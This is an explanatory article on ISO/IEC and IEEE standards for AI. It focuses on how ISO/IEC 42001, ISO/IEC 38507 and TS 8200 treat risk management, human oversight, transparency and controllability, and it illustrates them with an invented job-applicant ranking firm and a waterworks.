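# ISO, IEC and IEEE standards for AI: what they require on human oversight and transparency

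## What technical standards are and who writes the ones for AI

A technical standard is a document that records an agreed way to make, test, describe or manage something. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover vocabulary, data quality, risk management and testing, and several deal with how people supervise AI systems and what information they receive about them. Most of the widely cited ones come from three organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are both based in Geneva, and their members are national standards institutes. The IEEE, originally the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a US-based professional association that publishes standards through its IEEE Standards Association. None of the three is a public authority or can fine a company for ignoring its standards.

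### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Failing to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, does not by itself break the law. Any obligation to follow it comes from elsewhere, often from a contract. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require the supplier to follow the standard, and a supplier that signs the contract is then bound to do so. A public body can put the same condition into a tender, and a supplier that does not meet it loses the business but has not broken the law.

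Legislators can make compliance with a specific standard compulsory, or they can write a statute that presumes anyone who follows the standard has met the statute's requirements. The European Union took the second approach in its AI Act, using standards it commissioned for the purpose. Trade law also pushes governments to use standards in regulation. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, but it requires governments to base their mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the aim.

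On 13 March 2026, CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), without modification. CEN's national members then had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. That duty applies to the standards bodies, and companies remain as free to disregard ISO/IEC 42001 as they were before.

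### National votes and individual ballots

ISO and IEC work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes the AI standards. JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018, according to the history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO's page on the committee. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating countries, 16 observing countries and six published documents. A later catalogue page from the reseller iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, puts the number of documents at 45, though some are reports that contain no requirements.

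National bodies nominate experts, who draft the standards in working groups. In late 2024 the conveners of the five main groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. When a draft goes to a formal vote, each national body has one vote. It settles its position at home, usually in a mirror committee of companies, academics, officials and others. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which can see and comment on documents but cannot vote. SC 42's liaisons include the IEEE, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the European Commission and Consumers International.

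IEEE does not work through national bodies. A working group writes the draft, and members of the IEEE Standards Association can ask to join a separate group formed to vote on that document. The voters are individual engineers or scholars in some projects and companies or institutions in others. IEEE's rules stop any one interest category, such as producers or users, from dominating the voting group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. The working group must respond to comments that come with negative votes, and the voters then see the changes. IEEE's standards board gives final approval.

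Countries approve ISO/IEC standards, which gives those standards some weight in trade law and with regulators, while IEEE standards have the approval of a group of interested specialists. No one has shown by experiment that either kind of document works. A successful ballot is evidence of agreement, and people sometimes agree most easily on wording that leaves the hard choices to whoever uses the standard.

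### From committee draft to publication

An ISO/IEC project begins with a ballot on whether to take up the work, followed by working drafts. The first draft that the whole committee studies is the committee draft (CD). Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard (DIS) and goes to all national member bodies, including those outside the committee. ISO (2026) states in its May bulletin that at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve the DIS. The ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook, also require approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. A final draft (FDIS) then goes to a confirming vote under the same criteria, although a committee can skip this stage if the DIS passed and needs no technical change.

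ISO/IEC 42105, the planned guidance on human oversight, shows how long a standard can take. It is the ISO/IEC document most directly about the subject. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a ballot at its Berlin meeting in April 2023, and the German standards institute DIN, in its project entry *Information technology*, dates the start of work to that August. The committee-draft ballot opened on 20 December 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and the text reached the DIS ballot on 24 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The German public could comment until 16 February 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025). The August bulletin from ISO (2026) lists it neither among the final drafts circulated in July nor among that month's publications, so it was still a draft in the latest listings, more than three years after the Berlin meeting.

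Companies and consultants sometimes cite draft standards as though they were finished. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) carried the usual warning that the text could change without notice and "may not be referred to as an International Standard".

### Three kinds of ISO/IEC document

An International Standard has gone through the full procedure above. A Technical Specification, marked TS, covers a subject that is still developing, or one on which the committee does not yet agree enough to issue a full standard. It needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, and the committee may later turn it into an International Standard. This route is shorter but can still take more than one ballot. The Indian standards body BIS recorded in late 2024 that a specification on unwanted bias had gone to a second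 ballot before publication. A Technical Report, marked TR, only provides information. For example, SC 42's report on ethical and societal concerns gives an overview and states that it is not intended to advocate a particular set of values.

A document's rank does not determine whether it sets requirements. According to the scope statements that iTeh Standards reproduces, the International Standards on AI risk management and impact assessment provide guidance, while a lower-ranking Technical Specification on testing AI systems provides both requirements and guidance. Readers have to check a document's verbs to see what it requires.

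### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

ISO and IEC give four ordinary verbs fixed meanings, and IEEE uses them in much the same way. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. "Must" is reserved for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law. Take an invented clause:

> The organization shall appoint a person to oversee each AI system. The overseer should have the authority to stop the system. The organization may appoint an outside contractor. Long shifts can reduce an overseer's attention.

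A company fails this clause if it has no overseer. If its overseer has no authority to stop the system, an auditor could remark that the company disregarded advice but could not record a failure to conform. Hiring a contractor cannot count against the company, and the sentence about long shifts requires nothing, since it only states a fact the company might want to consider. If "shall" and "should" were swapped in the first two sentences, the company would no longer have to appoint an overseer, but any overseer it did appoint would have to be able to stop the system. A summary saying that the clause "covers human oversight" would be true of both versions, although their requirements differ.

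ISO/IEC 38507, which advises boards on the use of AI, states that the governing body "should ensure that oversight arrangements for AI are established", as quoted by Unified Compliance, a company that catalogues compliance rules. Because the word is "should", a board that establishes no such arrangements has gone against the advice but has not breached a requirement.

### Oversight, transparency and explainability

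In the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, *human oversight* means human control and monitoring of AI systems. A nurse who watches the output of a patient-monitoring system but cannot override it when it goes wrong has no control over it, so her oversight is incomplete. Whether she can step in depends partly on her training and authority and partly on the system's *controllability*, the degree to which a person or another outside agent can observe and change its state.

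ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary, defines the other two terms. *Transparency*, as a property of a system, means that appropriate information about the system is available to the relevant stakeholders. The vocabulary also has a sense for organisations, which concerns how they communicate their activities and decisions. *Explainability* is the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A credit-scoring system is fairly transparent but hardly explainable if the lender publishes its purpose, the origin of its training data and its error rates, but has no means of telling an applicant why the system turned her down. The reverse happens when the software shows a loan officer the factors behind each refusal, but the applicant never learns that software was involved.

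The definition of transparency depends on the words "appropriate" and "relevant" but does not define them. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the organisation that builds or runs the system usually decides which information is appropriate and for whom.

The vocabulary is being revised. Voting on a draft amendment about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, closed on 18 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to DIN's entry for a second amendment, also titled *Information technology*, that project began in October 2025.

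### The main documents

Certification is a written assurance from an independent body, after an audit, that an organisation or product meets a standard. Auditors need requirements to check, so a standard that contains only guidance cannot be used for certification. Among the ISO/IEC texts below, an ordinary organisation can seek a certificate only against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that issue those certificates, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them. The three IEEE standards contain requirements that an assessor could check, but IEEE's own certification programme for AI, CertifAIEd, uses separate criteria. The year in an IEEE standard's number is the year of approval, and publication can follow some months later.

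| Document | Year | Status in late 2026 | Subject | Certification against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Published; amendments in progress at last listing | Concepts and vocabulary | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Published | Managing AI risk | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | 2022 | Published | Advice to governing bodies on the use of AI | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Published; also a European standard since March 2026 | AI management system | Yes, for organisations |
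| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Published | AI system impact assessment | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Published | Requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No; a basis for accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | None yet | Draft International Standard at last listing | Human oversight | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | 2025 | Published | Taxonomy of information for transparency | No; a classification |
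| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025 | Published Technical Specification | Methods for explainability | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | 2024 | Published Technical Specification | Controllability of automated AI systems | No established scheme |
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | Published | Addressing ethical concerns during system design | Possible in principle |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Published | Transparency of autonomous systems | Possible in principle |
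| IEEE 7003 | 2024 | Published | Algorithmic bias | Possible in principle |

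## How ISO/IEC 42001 works, from risk assessment to a list of controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation makes policy, assigns duties, handles risks and reviews its own work. It contains no test for an AI system to pass. An organisation that follows it creates an *AI management system*, the policies, objectives and processes through which it develops, provides or uses AI.

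India adopted the standard unchanged in July 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text. The requirements take up about twelve pages. Annex A lists 38 controls in four pages, and Annex B has twenty-five pages of guidance on how to carry them out. In this standard, a *control* is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test before release, a training course or a rule about who can approve a change.

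### A layout shared with quality and security standards

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. In all three, clause 5 covers leadership, clause 9 performance evaluation and clause 10 improvement. The directives that ISO/IEC (2021) issued to their committees require every management system standard that sets requirements to use the same clause numbers, titles, core definitions and basic text. Drafters mark this common text in blue and their own additions in black, and they have to justify any change to the common text.

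Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for its AI management system. This requirement comes from the common text and has little to do with AI in particular. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a draft revision of that text, is meant to bring climate into management system standards generally.

A company that already has a system for ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, can extend its internal audits, document controls and management meetings to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 also takes its central method from ISO/IEC 27001. The organisation chooses controls based on a risk assessment, compares them with a list in Annex A, and records the outcome in a *statement of applicability*. ISO 9001 has no such list of controls. The main addition for AI is a required assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and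 societies.

The directives also forbid a management system standard to include test methods or performance levels for the products of the organisation that follows it, which is why ISO/IEC 42001 has none. Even if SC 42 had agreed on a maximum error rate for software that reads X-rays, it would have had to put the figure in a different document.

### Clauses 4 to 10 as one cycle

The requirements begin at clause 4, after the scope, references and definitions. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) fits them into the "plan, do, check, act" cycle used in older management standards. An organisation does not have to follow the printed order.

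The example used here to explain the clauses is an invented firm with forty employees that sells software for ranking job applicants. Employers install the software on their own computers, enter the applications they receive and get a ranked list.

**Clause 4, context and scope.** The firm must consider what its software is for and determine its own role. It is both the producer and the provider of the system, employers are its customers, and applicants are the people subject to the system. It must also identify the relevant *interested parties*, meaning those who can affect its decisions, be affected by them or see themselves as affected. It then determines what they require and which of those requirements its management system will address. An applicant who wants to know why she was ranked 80th is an interested party, but the firm decides whether to address her wish, unless a law decides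 this.

The firm then writes down the boundaries of its management system. A large company can limit the system to one division or product, since the standard allows the "organization" to be part of a larger entity. "Top management" then means whoever runs that part.

**Clause 5 (leadership)** requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Management must communicate the policy to staff but need only make it available to outsiders "as appropriate". It must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how well it performs.

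**Clause 6 (planning)** covers the risk work described below. It also requires the organisation to set AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". For each objective, the organisation determines what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be completed, and how it will evaluate the result.

**Clause 7 (support)** requires the organisation to provide money and people, keep evidence that its staff are competent, make them aware of the policy, and decide what to communicate to whom. The organisation also has to control its documents, for instance by tracking versions and preventing improper changes.

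**Clause 8 (operation)** requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. It must implement its chosen controls, monitor whether they work, and control relevant products and services from suppliers. It must also repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change. For the invented firm, a new ranking model would be such a change.

**Clause 9 (evaluation)** requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when. At planned intervals, it must also conduct internal audits, which compare the management system with the standard and the organisation's own rules. Its own staff or an outside party acting on its behalf can do this, provided the audits are objective and impartial. The external audit for a certificate is separate and is covered in "How certification works and what a certificate covers". Top management then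 reviews the audit results, the measurements, any changes in what interested parties need, and the trend in *nonconformities* (failures to meet a requirement).

**Clause 10** covers correction. Suppose the firm discovers that its staff released a version of the software without a fairness test that its procedure requires. It must deal with that release, find out why staff skipped the test, and check whether the same thing has happened or could happen elsewhere. After acting on the cause, it must review whether the remedy worked. Decisions from the management review and changes made after failures then feed into the next round of planning.

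Much of this would be the same in a standard on quality or energy use. Clause 6.1, and the parts of clause 8 that put it into practice, deal most directly with how an AI system might affect people.

### Setting risk criteria and measuring against them

An organisation first sets its *risk criteria*, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard requires these criteria but leaves the organisation to choose their values. The invented firm has made fairness one of its AI objectives, so it needs a way to tell when a difference between groups of applicants is too large. It decides that people in any group it tests must reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the rate of equally qualified people outside the group.

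Next comes a process for assessing risks. Repeated assessments have to be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results, so a manager's hunch written down once a year would not do. The organisation then has to:

- identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives;
- assess what would happen to the organisation, to individuals and to societies if those risks materialised;
- assess how likely they are, where that is applicable;
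- determine the level of each risk, compare it with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first.

The first item on that list makes the risk assessment depend on the organisation's objectives. A company with no fairness objective would start its search for risks from different objectives than a company that has one. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, and seven sources of risk, such as poor training data and a high level of automation. The annex is only informative, so an organisation can pick from it or ignore it.

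The firm's software learned from the past decisions of recruiters, who often passed over people who had taken a career break to raise children or recover from illness. The firm suspects that the software does the same. To check, it runs the software on 2,000 old applications that independent reviewers judged equally strong, half of them from people with a break of at least a year. The software shortlists 400 of the 1,000 people without a break (40%) and 240 of the 1,000 with one (24%). The second rate is 60% of the first, well below the firm's minimum of 80%, so the firm puts the risk at the top of its list.

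### Assessing effects on people and societies

Clause 6.1.4 requires an *AI system impact assessment*, a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. It comes last in clause 6.1, but the organisation has to consider its results in the risk assessment in clause 6.1.2, so in practice the two run together or the impact assessment goes first.

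The assessment must determine the possible consequences of deploying the system, of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of the technical and social setting and the relevant jurisdictions. Annex B is useful for a product that ranks applicants because it advises organisations to consider effects on people's "life opportunities" and includes employment among its examples of possible effects on society.

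This helps the firm notice harms that a risk assessment limited to lawsuits and lost sales could miss. An applicant who is ranked too low loses a chance at an interview, perhaps for a job she badly needed, but this may cost the firm nothing because she will probably never learn why she was rejected. The firm can also easily foresee misuse, since a busy employer might reject the bottom half of the list unread. And if most of the large employers in a town bought the same software, they could all reject the same people.

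Clause 8.4 requires organisations to carry out impact assessments, and neither it nor clause 6.1.4 limits them to systems with a high potential impact, although Dhiman describes the requirement that way. Annex B does advise organisations to set down the circumstances that call for an assessment, such as sensitive data or a high level of automation, which leaves them some judgement about when to do one and how thoroughly.

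The organisation has to document the result of the assessment and consider it, but a serious finding does not by itself stop a release. Under clause 6.1.4, the organisation "can" make the result available to interested parties where appropriate, but it does not have to publish anything. ISO/IEC 42005 gives fuller guidance on carrying out and recording these assessments.

### Choosing controls and accepting what remains

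Once the organisation knows which risks need attention, it selects *treatment options*. ISO/IEC 42001 does not list these options. In ordinary risk management they include giving up the activity, reducing the risk, sharing it with someone else and accepting it. The organisation then determines every control it needs to carry out the options it selected.

The organisation has to turn to Annex A only after that, to verify that it has not left out a necessary control. Clause 6.1.3 starts from the organisation's own risks, although companies often treat the annex as a form to fill in from top to bottom. The clause also requires the organisation to identify any controls it needs that Annex A lacks, and to consider the guidance in Annex B.

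The results go into a *treatment plan* and the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. "Designated management" must then approve the plan and accept the *residual risk*, the risk left once the controls are in place. The clause does not require the person who signs to be at the top of the organisation or independent of the team that built the product.

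The invented firm decides to reduce the risk. It removes employment dates from the information the model receives, rebalances the training data and adds a comparison between groups to its release tests. When it repeats the trial, the software again shortlists 400 of the 1,000 people without a career break, and now 330 of the 1,000 with one. The ratio rises to 82.5%, just above the bar. People who have taken a break still do worse than equally qualified people who have not, and the head of product signs the firm's acceptance of that remaining difference.

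### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A sorts its controls into nine groups, numbered from A.2 because A.1 is an introduction.

| Group | Subject | Number of controls | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 | Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 | Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data a system uses |
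| A.5 | Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess and document possible effects on individuals |
| A.6 | AI system life cycle | 9 | Define measures for verifying and validating a system |
| A.7 | Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| A.8 | Information for interested parties | 4 | Give them a way to report adverse impacts |
| A.9 | Use of AI systems | 3 | Use a system according to its intended uses |
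| A.10 | Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers |
| **Total** | | **38** | |

Each group opens with one objective, except A.6, which has two parts, each with its own objective. The annex therefore has ten objectives, although summaries such as Dhiman's usually give nine.

Most of the controls require an organisation to define, document or assign something. Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires measures for verifying and validating a system and criteria for their use, but does not specify what result is good enough. A few go further, such as A.7.4, which requires an organisation to ensure that its data meet its quality requirements, though the organisation writes those requirements itself.

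The introduction to Annex A states that organisations do not have to use all of its controls and can design their own. The annex is still labelled "normative", which in ISO documents marks material that counts towards conformity, as opposed to "informative" background, and its controls use "shall". Each "shall" takes effect once an organisation determines that it needs that control, because clause 8.1 then requires it to implement what it chose. If a company has not carried out a control it selected, an auditor can record a nonconformity. If the company excluded the control, the auditor has to examine its reasons instead.

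A company could exclude some controls from its statement of applicability and still have to do the work. Control A.2.2 calls for a documented AI policy, which clause 5.2 already requires, and control A.5.2 calls for an impact assessment process, which clause 6.1.4 already requires.

### Annex B, which is normative and still optional

The "normative" label is even odder on Annex B, which repeats the controls with "should" in place of "shall" and adds advice under each one. (B.7.6, on preparing data, still uses "shall", probably by mistake.) According to the annex's introduction, the guidance will not always be suitable or sufficient, organisations can modify it or replace it with their own methods, and they do not have to justify in the statement of applicability which parts they used.

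Clause 6.1.3 still requires an organization to consider the guidance in Annex B. An auditor can ask the invented firm to show that it did this when it planned its controls. If the firm considered a piece of advice and decided against it, it has not breached a requirement, as long as the control itself is in place.

Most of the concrete material is in Annex B. On verification and validation, it recommends setting out how to evaluate whether the people who make decisions with a system's output, or who are subject to those decisions, can adequately interpret it. Doing so would be valuable for software that ranks applicants, but a firm can leave it out and still list control A.6.2.4 as "included" in its statement of applicability, without explaining the omission there. Similarly, human oversight comes up repeatedly in Annex B but has no control of its own in Annex A.

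### Three lines of a statement of applicability

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises that every Annex A control has to appear in the statement with a justification, whether the organisation includes or excludes it, and that auditors start from this document. The standard prescribes no format. A table with a row for each control is a convenient one, and three rows of the invented firm's version might look like this:

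| Control | Decision | Justification | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Included | Risk 7: the software ranks people with career breaks too low. Overall accuracy figures would not reveal this. | Compares shortlisting rates before each release and holds back any version with a ratio below 80% |
| A.7.4, quality of data | Included | Risk 7 arises from past hiring decisions in the training data. | Sets a minimum share of successful applicants with career breaks and checks each new data set against it |
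| A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Excluded | The firm develops and sells the software but uses no AI system itself within the scope of its management system. Employers decide whether and how to use the product. | Nothing under this control; agreements with customers set out who is responsible for what, under A.10.2 |

The two included controls are linked to a numbered risk, so a reader can trace the release test back to the 60% result. A note to the standard's definition of the statement calls for this kind of link, since the document has to reflect all identified risks and the measures taken against them.

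The exclusion rests on a fact about the firm that an auditor can check. That fact would no longer hold if, for example, the developers began using an AI coding assistant to build the product, because the firm would then be a user of AI within its own scope. Excluding A.9.2 also does not remove the risk, identified in the impact assessment, that employers might reject the lower half of the list without reading it. The firm needs another control for that risk, perhaps clear information for users under A.8.2. Under Annex B, a supplier can treat a risk by giving customers the information they need to deal with it themselves.

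Under clause 6.1.3, a firm can exclude a control because the risk assessment does not show a need for it or because outside requirements, such as laws, do not call for it. The clause introduces these reasons with "can include", so others are possible, though some would be hard to defend. For example, control A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. If the firm excluded it because applicants deal only with employers, an auditor could fairly point out that the applicants are the people at risk and that employers have little reason to pass on their complaints.

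Few outsiders see statements of applicability, though some companies share them. The software company SAP offers one for its AI management system, based on the controls in Annex A.

### Why two conforming firms can differ so widely

A second vendor with identical software and test results could set its threshold at 50% instead of 80%. The original ratio of 60% would then be acceptable, and the vendor could sell the version that the first firm felt obliged to repair. It could go through every step of clause 6.1, write up its reasoning and have a manager accept the remaining risk.

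The second vendor is not entirely free. Its AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which would include any laws against discrimination in hiring. It also has to consider what its impact assessment found about applicants, and an auditor might press it on how it arrived at 50%. But no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 makes 50% too low, and the bar is only one of the things on which the two vendors could differ. The standard also leaves them to decide:

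- which products and departments the management system covers;
- what their AI objectives are;
- how they assess risks and how often they repeat the exercise;
- which controls they need, and how far to follow the guidance on them;
- what they measure once the system is running;
- which manager accepts the remaining risk;
- how much of all this they show to outsiders.

There is a good case for this much freedom. The standard is for organisations of any size or type, and its definition of an organisation includes sole traders as well as corporations. Annex D lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as example sectors. A ratio of shortlisting rates is irrelevant to a company that predicts when wind turbines will fail, and an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be unacceptable in cancer diagnosis. A numerical limit strict enough to be useful in one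 of these fields would therefore be unsuitable in another. General wording also goes out of date slowly, as CEN's adoption of the text without changes suggests.

The law also varies between countries. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, data protection officer Henry Davies points out that the standard's neutrality between jurisdictions may suit a multinational that wants a single framework for the whole group.

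The standard may not work equally well for organisations of every size. On 26 April 2024, four months after its publication, SC 42 approved a proposal for a handbook to help small and medium-sized enterprises use it, according to committee resolutions held by BIS. ISO also lists ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, as a project at an early stage. These plans suggest that not everyone finds the standard easy to apply. It allows the extent of documentation to vary with an organisation's size and complexity, so a firm of forty people can keep its paperwork shorter than a bank's, but the firm still needs someone who knows how to set a sensible risk criterion.

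This flexibility mainly disadvantages people who have to rely on someone else's management system. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and thinks it will disappoint organisations that want a complete template for regulating themselves. Dhiman observes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. An employer choosing between the two vendors can tell from their conformity that each has a bar and a procedure for applying it, but not that one bar is at 80% and the other at 50%.

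To find that out, the employer would need to see the vendors' risk criteria, test results and statements of applicability, and the standard places no general duty on either vendor to share them. Vendors must make documentation of the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but they judge what is appropriate. A large employer can make disclosure a condition of the purchase. The difference between 50% and 80% matters most to an applicant with a career break, but she cannot set such a condition because she has no contract with the vendor.

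## What the ISO/IEC documents ask of human oversight and control

In the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the phrase "human oversight" occurs only in Annex B, the guidance that an organisation must consider but can decide not to follow. It does not appear in the main requirements in clauses 4 to 10 or in any of the 38 controls in Annex A. The clauses come closest in a note to clause 4.1, which includes "AI governance and oversight professionals" in a long list of possible roles.

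### Seven passages in Annex B

The phrase appears under seven of the controls that Annex B explains.

| Passage | Subject of the control | Guidance on human oversight | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.3.2 | Roles and responsibilities | Oversight is one of twelve areas that may need someone in charge | can |
| B.4.6 | Human resources | The people a system needs may include some with oversight roles | can |
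| B.5.3 | Records of impact assessments | The record may cover the part humans play, including the oversight tools and processes available to avoid harm | can |
| B.6.1.3 | Development processes | Developers take oversight requirements into account, especially if the system can affect people | should |
| B.8.2 | Information for users | Users may need to know when a system requires oversight, and how and when to override it | can |
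| B.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | The organisation decides at which stages to build in oversight, and trains the overseers | should |
| B.9.4 | Intended use | Deployment may take extra resources so that people carry out the required oversight | can |

Only B.6.1.3 and B.9.3 recommend something about oversight with a plain "should". The other five mention it only as a possibility.

B.9.3 has the most detail. Its examples include human reviewers who check a system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions. They also include monitoring accuracy, reporting concerns, and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate. Overseers should understand the system's instructions and their own duties, and the impact assessment can help an organisation judge how much oversight it needs. None of the seven passages covers how much time an overseer has, how many systems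 one person can watch, or how to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

A company could therefore carry out every control in Annex A and still run a system that nobody can interrupt, unless its risk assessment, its suppliers' instructions or the law required someone who could. It would have to define roles, though not necessarily an overseer's, and monitor the system's performance, which it could do with software.

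### How oversight can still become binding

The invented firm from the previous section sells software that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment found that busy employers might reject the bottom half of a list without reading those applications. Suppose its user instructions therefore now require a recruiter to open every application before rejecting anyone. One of its customers, an invented retail chain, also follows ISO/IEC 42001.

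If the chain concludes from its own risk assessment that it needs a recruiter's check to avoid losing good applicants, that check becomes a necessary control under clause 6.1.3, and the chain has to carry it out even though Annex A has nothing like it. A note to the clause adds that organisations can take such extra controls from existing sources.

The supplier's instructions can have the same effect. Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to ensure that it uses an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If the chain has included A.9.4 in its statement, an auditor can check whether it follows the supplier's instruction to open every application. This duty depends on what the supplier writes, and a manual that says only "use responsibly" does not create it.

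The chain could also set an AI objective for oversight under clause 6.2, such as having recruiters catch nine out of ten planted ranking errors. It would then have to monitor its progress.

Clauses 4.2 and 5.2 require the chain to take laws and contracts into account, since its AI policy commits it to meeting applicable requirements. In the European Union, these can include Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. Such a law binds the chain whether or not it follows the standard, but if it does, its managers also have to plan for how to meet that law.

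Once a duty exists, other clauses support it. Clause 7.2 requires evidence that people whose work affects the AI's performance are competent, which would cover the recruiters. Under clause 9.2, internal auditors check what the chain does against both its own rules and the standard.

Much still depends on how the chain words its control. Suppose a recruiter opens and rejects 600 applications in 40 minutes, one every four seconds. If the control requires only that a recruiter open each application, she has followed it. If it also requires a written reason for each rejection and she gave none, the chain has a nonconformity. If the chain's monitoring shows that the control is not effective, clause 8.1 requires the chain only to consider corrective action.

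### What boards should do under ISO/IEC 38507

ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), is written for an organisation's *governing body*, such as a company's directors or a charity's trustees. It defines *oversight* as monitoring how the organisation implements its policies and manages the work that follows from them, so that the organisation can adapt to changing circumstances. A board can do this without seeing an AI system's output. The recruiter who checks a ranking exercises human oversight in the narrower sense, and a company can have either kind without the other.

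According to the extracts in Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain human oversight over artificial intelligence systems*, clause 6.2 of the document advises boards to ensure that oversight is appropriate to the risks of the organisation's AI, and it lists "adequate human oversight" during use. It also mentions someone who has the authority to make decisions, or knows whom to ask for one, and who knows whom to report back to. Under clause 6.3, the board should monitor the types of decision that the automated systems produce and direct management to keep those systems within acceptable bounds.

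An AI system can go from presenting options to carrying out an action with no human involved, and ISO/IEC 38507 says this possibility "should be a major consideration for the governing body". At the retail chain, the software might at first only rank applicants. If a manager later connects it to the email system so that it sends rejections to everyone below rank 50, the model and its error rate stay the same, but no recruiter checks for mistakes before the rejections go out. That connection might take an afternoon to set up, and a board that reviews only purchases of new AI systems would miss it.

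The document also notes that automated systems can make some decisions in fractions of a second, and that learning systems can change faster than the human controls meant to keep them compliant. It warns that instructions that work for staff can fail for software. For example, a colleague would understand "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", but the phrase is too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly.

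Boards can respond by reviewing their use of AI more often, improving their own knowledge of it, or setting up subcommittees on risk, audit or ethics. They should also be willing to change or abandon projects. Nearly all of this is advice, but the wording on accountability is unqualified: the governing body remains accountable for everything the organisation does, and this "cannot be delegated". Directors should therefore take responsibility for the use of AI instead of attributing it to the system. If poor training or oversight leads to harm, they can face penalties or removal from office, though courts, regulators or shareholders would impose these, since ISO and IEC cannot.

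### What makes a system controllable

Appointing and training an overseer doesn't help if the system has no means of accepting a correction. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It uses *control* in the engineering sense of monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ, so a training course, which can be a control in ISO/IEC 42001, is not one in TS 8200.

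The specification requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes.

Its terms are easier to follow with an example. A hypothetical waterworks uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose based on the temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water. The treated water then spends twelve minutes in a tank before it passes an outlet valve and enters the town's pipes. An operator supervises the plant from a control room some distance away.

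A *system state* is a stage of the system's operation, represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics. The waterworks might have states called "automatic dosing", "fixed dose" and "outlet closed". The specification recommends that each state be meaningful for the plant's work, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations.

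A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one, so if the operator cannot tell whether the outlet valve is open, the plant counts as unsafe until she can. A system can be safe without operating correctly. With the outlet closed, the plant fails to deliver water, but it is safe for as long as the town has water in reserve. A button that switched off the AI system and the chlorine pump but left the outlet open would be dangerous, because it would send untreated water to the town. Designers therefore have to decide which state the system should go to before they decide what a stop button does.

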